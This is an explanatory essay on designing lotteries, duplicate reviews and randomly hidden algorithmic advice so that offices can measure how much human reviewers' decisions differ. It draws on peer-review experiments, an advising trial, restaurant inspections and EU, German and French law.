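Most studies of chance assignment rely on arrangements that an institution adopted for its own convenience and can end without noticing what it has lost. The patent office's routing software, for example, sends examiners in the same unit different kinds of work. An agency, hospital or company that wants its reviewers' influence to stay measurable can run its own lottery instead. The procedure has five steps:

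1. On arrival, give each case a serial number and save its type, its risk score and the other facts on file.
2. Draw whether the case enters the lottery or follows the usual route.
3. For a lottery case, draw the reviewer from the people on duty who are qualified for that type.
4. Send a small random share of lottery cases to a second reviewer as well, and hide the advice from each reviewer in a few randomly chosen weeks.
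5. Record the reviewer's first judgement, the advice, the final decision and, where possible, the later result.

### Which cases enter the lottery

The simplest design randomly assigns every case except those on a short written list of exclusions, such as emergencies and follow-ups that belong to an earlier reviewer. The exclusions must depend only on facts known before the draw. If the office can include only part of its caseload, it should choose that part at random too. Supervisors would probably choose routine cases, and the results would then describe only routine work.

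The share of cases that must be assigned by lottery depends on how many each reviewer needs for a reliable measurement. Suppose each reviewer decides 1,500 cases a year and needs 530 lottery cases. The lottery then has to cover about 35% of the caseload, and supervisors can assign the rest as they like.

### A draw that outsiders can check

The software draws reviewers separately for each type of case. A hospital might draw among the radiologists on shift who are qualified to read chest scans, and separately among those who read brain scans. To keep workloads even, the software can shuffle the names of eight eligible reviewers, assign the next eight cases in that order, and shuffle again. The clerks who register cases shouldn't see the order, even for past cases, because anyone who knows who got the first seven cases can work out who will get the eighth.

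An outside auditor can let people check the draw without letting them predict it. At the start of the year, the auditor picks a long secret number and publishes its digital fingerprint, a short code that anyone can calculate from the number but that doesn't reveal it. The software assigns each case by combining the secret number with the case's serial number and the list of eligible reviewers. At the end of the year, the auditor reveals the number, and anyone with access to the log can confirm that it matches the fingerprint and rerun every draw. If a manager has steered a case to a particular person, the rerun will give a different name.

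A manager could still interfere by cancelling a case and registering it again, or by taking someone off the duty list for an hour. The log therefore needs serial numbers without gaps and a record of every change to the list. If a reviewer has to hand a case back, the office draws another reviewer and notes the reason, but the analysis still counts the case under the reviewer drawn first.

### What to record

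A study of college advising shows how an incomplete log limits what researchers can learn. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, examined a trial at Georgia State University, where advisers used software that flags students at risk. The trial randomly assigned 520 of 1,037 students to more intensive advising, and their graduation rate rose by 7%. That result combines the effects of the software, specially trained advisers and smaller caseloads. Because the software's past predictions were unavailable, the researchers couldn't tell when an adviser had departed from them.

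Schechtman and colleagues instead matched students with similar administrative records and tested whether the advisers' actions were still associated with the students' later results. Five of the 20 recorded types of action passed, and these made up 67% of all actions, so the researchers estimate that about two thirds of actions were potentially "expertly targeted". This figure is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, because it counts every action of a type that passed. An association can also have other causes. For example, students who ask for next term's timetable may already plan to enrol.

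Schechtman and colleagues propose that future trials randomly assign advisers to students and record the software's output and how advisers used it. This would be a clear improvement, but only three of the trial's advisers worked at any one time. With three advisers, the standard error of the estimated variance between them is at least as large as the estimate. Random assignment also can't separate the adviser's contribution from the software's if every adviser uses the software, so a trial would have to hide the software's advice at random as well.

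| What the system saves | When | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Case type, score and facts on file | Before the draw | To check that reviewers received similar cases |
| Eligible reviewers and the one drawn | At the draw | To let an auditor rerun the draw |
| The reviewer's first judgement | Before the advice appears | To compare opinions before and after the advice |
| The advice, whether the reviewer saw it, and the software version | When the case opens | To measure overrides and notice updates |
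| The final decision and who made it | When the case closes | To calculate the spread |
| The later result, such as an appeal or injury | Months afterwards | To judge whether overrides helped |

Asking reviewers for a first judgement may change their final decisions, because someone who has committed to an answer may be slower to give it up. The office can ask for first judgements in a random fifth of the lottery cases and compare the final decisions with those in the rest. If the two groups differ, the first judgements are still useful, but the office has to measure the spread in ordinary work from the other four fifths.

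### Hiding the advice in a few weeks

The software should calculate and save its advice even when reviewers don't see it, which Wang and Baiocchi call silent deployment. They show that hiding advice case by case gives biased results when reviewers come to rely on it too much, grow tired of its alerts or gradually learn when to trust it. Hiding it for whole weeks, chosen at random for each reviewer, reduces but doesn't eliminate this spillover between cases. With this design, the office would mostly learn how experienced users decide when they lose the tool. To learn how people decide when they have never had it, the office can randomize the date on which new staff first see the advice.

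A small arm without the advice can be used to measure the advice's average effect, but not how it changes the spread between reviewers. Suppose each of the 40 reviewers works without the advice in one week out of 20. About 1,060 of the 21,200 lottery cases fall in those weeks, so the difference in average decision rates has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, or more if cases in the same week resemble each other. But each reviewer has only about 26 such cases, so a spread below about 6.5 points would usually be indistinguishable from noise. Pooling four years would lower that limit to about 3 points, if the staff and software changed little.

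### Sending some cases to two reviewers

The best-documented use of duplicate cases comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the experiment they ran as programme chairs in 2014. They split the reviewers at random into two committees and sent about 10% of the papers to both. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, one committee accepted 43 and the other 44, so comparing acceptance rates would have shown almost no difference between them. But they disagreed on 43 papers (26%), and each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

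The reviewers' scores suggest why. Cortes and Lawrence divided the variance of the scores into a part shared by all reviewers of a paper (1.28), a part due to each reviewer's general generosity (0.24), and a part due to that reviewer's opinion of the particular paper (1.27). The spread measures only general generosity, which accounts for 16% of the variance between reviewers of the same paper.

The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 on 882 papers, and the two committees for each paper disagreed on 23% of them (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*). Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35%. The organisers then showed chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the committees had disagreed. Of the chairs' replies, 48% called the paper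 borderline, 45% stood by their own decision and 7% said the other committee was right.

An office can copy several details of the 2021 design. Each duplicate looked like an ordinary submission, and its two committees reported to different senior chairs and didn't know about each other. The organisers warned authors in the call for papers that there would be experiments, and an ethics board reviewed the plan. The organisers also decided beforehand that when committees disagreed, they would accept the paper unless one committee had found a fatal flaw. This rule added 92 accepted papers and raised the acceptance rate from 24.6% to 25.6%.

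A benefits office could likewise give the applicant the more favourable of the two decisions. At a child-protection hotline, leniency towards the family may endanger the child, so a third reviewer who hasn't seen the other decisions should settle the case.

In 50 pairs, authors wrote replies only for the copy of their paper with better reviews. An office avoids this problem by duplicating only the review, without asking the applicant for anything twice. At a hotline, the second caseworker could work from the file and a recording of the call.

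Duplicating 10% of papers raised the conference's workload by about 10%, but an office can duplicate a smaller share. Duplicating 2% of the 21,200 lottery cases would give 424 pairs of decisions, and a disagreement rate near 25% would then have a standard error of 2.1 points. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a review of experiments on peer review, Boudreau (2026) also sees substantial scope for designs that provide more information with less disruption.

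Government agencies can sustain random checks of this size. *Quality review of mass adjudication* studies the US Board of Veterans Appeals, which sent a random 5–10% of its judges' draft opinions to staff attorneys for nearly 15 years. But those attorneys saw the judges' drafts, and measuring disagreement requires a second reviewer who decides without seeing the first decision.

### How many cases each reviewer needs

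The variance formula gives the number of cases each reviewer must decide. Suppose reviewers grant about half of all cases, so that a rate based on $n$ cases has a noise variance of $2500/n$ squared points. If all $J$ reviewers were identical, the estimated variance between them would have a standard error of $\sqrt{2/(J-1)}\times 2500/n$. A true variance of $\sigma^2$ reaches the edge of statistical significance when it equals 1.96 of these standard errors, so

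$$n\approx1.96\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{J-1}}\times\frac{2500}{\sigma^2}.$$

For a spread of 2 points, this gives 277 cases per reviewer with 40 reviewers and 174 with 100. A study of that size would be too small, because it would miss significance about half the time even though the spread is real. Researchers usually plan for 80% power, which is a four-in-five chance of detecting the spread. The numbers below achieve that power and come from the chi-squared distribution, which describes how sample variances vary.

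| Reviewers | Cases each to detect a spread of 2 points | 3 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,590 | 700 | 250 |
| 40 | 530 | 240 | 85 |
| 100 | 300 | 130 | 50 |

For a spread of 2 points, the larger office needs fewer cases per reviewer but more in total, 30,000 against 21,200. If reviewers grant only 10% of cases, the noise is smaller and the 40 reviewers need about 190 cases each instead of 530. Reviewers need more cases if cases arrive in batches or if decisions on related cases are correlated.

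Showing that the spread has changed takes more data than showing that it exists. With 40 reviewers and 530 cases each per year, a fall from 5 points to 3 would be about 2.2 standard errors from zero, so the office would have only a slightly better than even chance of detecting it. This calculation treats the 40 reviewers as a sample of the people the office might employ. An office that expects to track such a change should assign more cases at random from the start, since it can't randomize past cases.

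### What a small office can learn

An office with five reviewers who each decide 300 lottery cases would reliably detect only a spread of about 7 points or more. A small office can pool its results with similar offices, as long as each office draws its own cases at random and the analysis compares reviewers only with colleagues in the same office. Ten offices of five reviewers provide about as much information on the spread as one office of 41.

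It can also have all five reviewers judge the same 60 closed cases without consulting each other. Since everyone sees the same files, the mix of cases can't explain differences between their rates, and each file gives ten pairs of reviewers to compare. As with hypothetical cases, people may decide closed files differently from live ones.

*Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) describes a similar project on live cases, with food inspectors in Seattle and the surrounding King County. The county assigns inspectors mainly by postal area, so an inspector who reports more violations may simply have worse restaurants. Ho and Elias randomly chose half the inspectors for a peer-review programme. For 16 weeks, these inspectors spent one day a week visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague, and the two scored each restaurant separately.

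The pairs cited major violations differently in 60% of inspections. An inspection covers many items, and a difference on one is enough to count, so this figure is not directly comparable to the 23% at NeurIPS. If two inspectors disagreed on 4.5% of items, and each inspection covered 20 unrelated items, about 60% of their inspections would contain at least one disagreement.

The county used the disagreements to choose which rules to clarify in training. Peer review then increased the number of violations detected by 17 to 19%, and the inspectors became more consistent when they worked alone. Ho explains that the increase came from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite violations, which narrowed the differences between inspectors. Substantial differences remained, and the results don't show that the restaurants became safer. But a small office can learn from each disagreement, even if it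 has too few reviewers to estimate a spread. The county made peer review permanent, with sessions every month or two.

### What the law requires and forbids

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must supply such systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, detect anomalies and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article doesn't require anyone to measure whether overseers change any decisions. An office whose reviewers approve everything could comply with its wording by providing good training and a working override button.

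The Act does require some of the records needed for such a measurement. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. A yearly measurement needs those logs for longer, along with the reviewers' first judgements, which the software doesn't generate.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI covered by EU product legislation, including medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. An office that starts its lottery now could have a year of figures before the first of these dates.

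Under Article 101 of the German constitution, nobody may be denied their "lawful judge". Each court therefore adopts a plan before the year begins that assigns cases by general rules, such as the order of arrival or the first letter of the defendant's surname. This is meant to prevent anyone from choosing the judge. A lottery serves the same aim, but it doesn't fix the judge in advance, so a court would need a legal opinion before introducing one.

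A German court may not need a lottery if its plan already distributes cases in order of arrival, because that is as good as random when lawyers can't time their filings to get a particular judge. Assigning cases by surname is less reliable, since surnames can be related to nationality. The guarantee covers courts, so it doesn't prevent a benefits agency or a hospital from drawing reviewers by lot.

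In France, Article 33 of a justice reform law of March 2019 bans reusing the identity data of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. Offenders face up to five years in prison. The ban would clearly cover a league table of named judges, as it would many of the American studies of asylum and bail. It is less clear whether the ban covers a single figure for a whole court, which doesn't describe any one judge, but calculating it means comparing judges. The ban doesn't cover caseworkers, doctors or patent examiners.

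### Objections and how to meet them

The lottery can draw only among people qualified for each case type, which keeps most of its benefit. This addresses staff objections that it would waste expertise, for example by having a specialist in infant injuries spend the morning on school absences. The office can measure any remaining loss by comparing lottery cases with those that follow the usual route, because chance decides which cases go where. If the lottery cases lead to more successful appeals or more injuries, the office should narrow the pools. A lottery can't work for a case type with only one specialist, where the best available check is an occasional second opinion from a neighbouring field.

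Assigning reviewers by lottery gives applicants with the same type of case the same chance of a lenient reviewer, and it stops insiders from arranging a favourable assignment. Applicants may still feel that a lottery is an unfair way to settle something important, but the usual route also gives some people a strict reviewer. The lottery doesn't make the differences between reviewers fair. Once an office has published a large spread between reviewers, it should try to reduce the differences that have no good reason, for example through training or a second review of borderline cases.

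Reviewers may also behave differently because they know the office is measuring them. For example, Ho and Elias report that after King County began posting restaurant grades for customers, inspectors cited fewer critical violations, although independent observers found no appreciable improvement in food handling. In *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness*, a review of ways to make officials' decisions more consistent, Ho and Sherman (2017) likewise conclude that measuring and paying for performance worsens the trade-off between quantity and quality.

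Where an agency wants proof that people still matter, reviewers may be tempted to override the advice for show. Suppose each reviewer reverses a random 5% of their decisions. Someone who would have granted a share $p$ of cases now grants

$$0.95p+0.05(1-p)=0.05+0.9p.$$

Overrides go up, but the spread shrinks by 10%. Two reviewers who would have agreed on every case now disagree on 9.5% of them, and the duplicate sample would reveal this. If some reviewers reversed only refusals and others only approvals, the spread would rise too, and the office could learn that the overrides were worthless only from the later results. The office should therefore not set targets for overrides, disagreement or the spread.

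The log could also become a tool for watching staff. Most of it belongs in an ordinary case file, but the first judgements and the comparisons between colleagues are new. The office can replace names with codes, keep the key away from line managers, and agree in writing with staff representatives that the figures won't affect pay, promotion or discipline. In King County, staff feared that peer review would cause tension, and one inspector described an earlier attempt at standardization as "torture". But according to Ho, the inspectors learned from one another, and one wrote of feeling less alone. This account comes from the people who ran the project, and they used the results for training, not to rank anyone.

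The most serious objection is that hiding good advice can hurt people. In the Colorado trial, children had about 0.06 fewer injury-related hospital visits each when screening teams could see the risk score. If that estimate applied elsewhere, hiding a similar score in 1,000 children's cases would lead to about 60 more such visits. Hiding the advice is easier to justify when nobody knows yet whether it helps. Even then, the office should leave out the highest-risk cases and appoint someone outside the project who can stop the experiment if the results are bad.

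Once there is good evidence that the advice helps, the office can get much of the same information without hiding the advice from reviewers. Reviewers can record a first judgement and then see the advice before they decide, so every applicant benefits from it. The office can also have staff review closed cases without the advice to check whether they are losing the ability to work alone.

### What to publish and who should hold the data

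An annual report should give the corrected spread with its 95% interval, the average decision rate, and the number of reviewers and cases they are based on. It should include the variance estimate even if it is negative. The report should state what share of cases was randomly assigned, which types the office left out, how many cases software decided alone, and whether the reviewers received similar cases. It should also give the disagreement rate from the duplicates, the average effect of hiding the advice, and the later results of overrides. Because the spread can fall for several reasons, the report should note new software versions, staff turnover and rule changes.

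The office should publish its analysis plan before the year begins. Ho and Elias write that political pressure for good results caused tension around the evaluation of the restaurant grades, and that committing to a plan in advance prevents researchers from trying different calculations until they get the result they want.

An independent body, such as an audit office, an inspector general or a university, should hold the data under a written agreement, so that neither the managers whose office is under study nor the company that sells the software controls it. The agreement can limit what researchers see. In the advising study, the Georgia State institute that ran the trial shared only records without students' names. The body that holds the data should keep the key to the reviewers' codes separately and let other researchers repeat the analysis on coded records. Each reviewer should be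 able to see their own figures, with the margin of error, but not their colleagues'.
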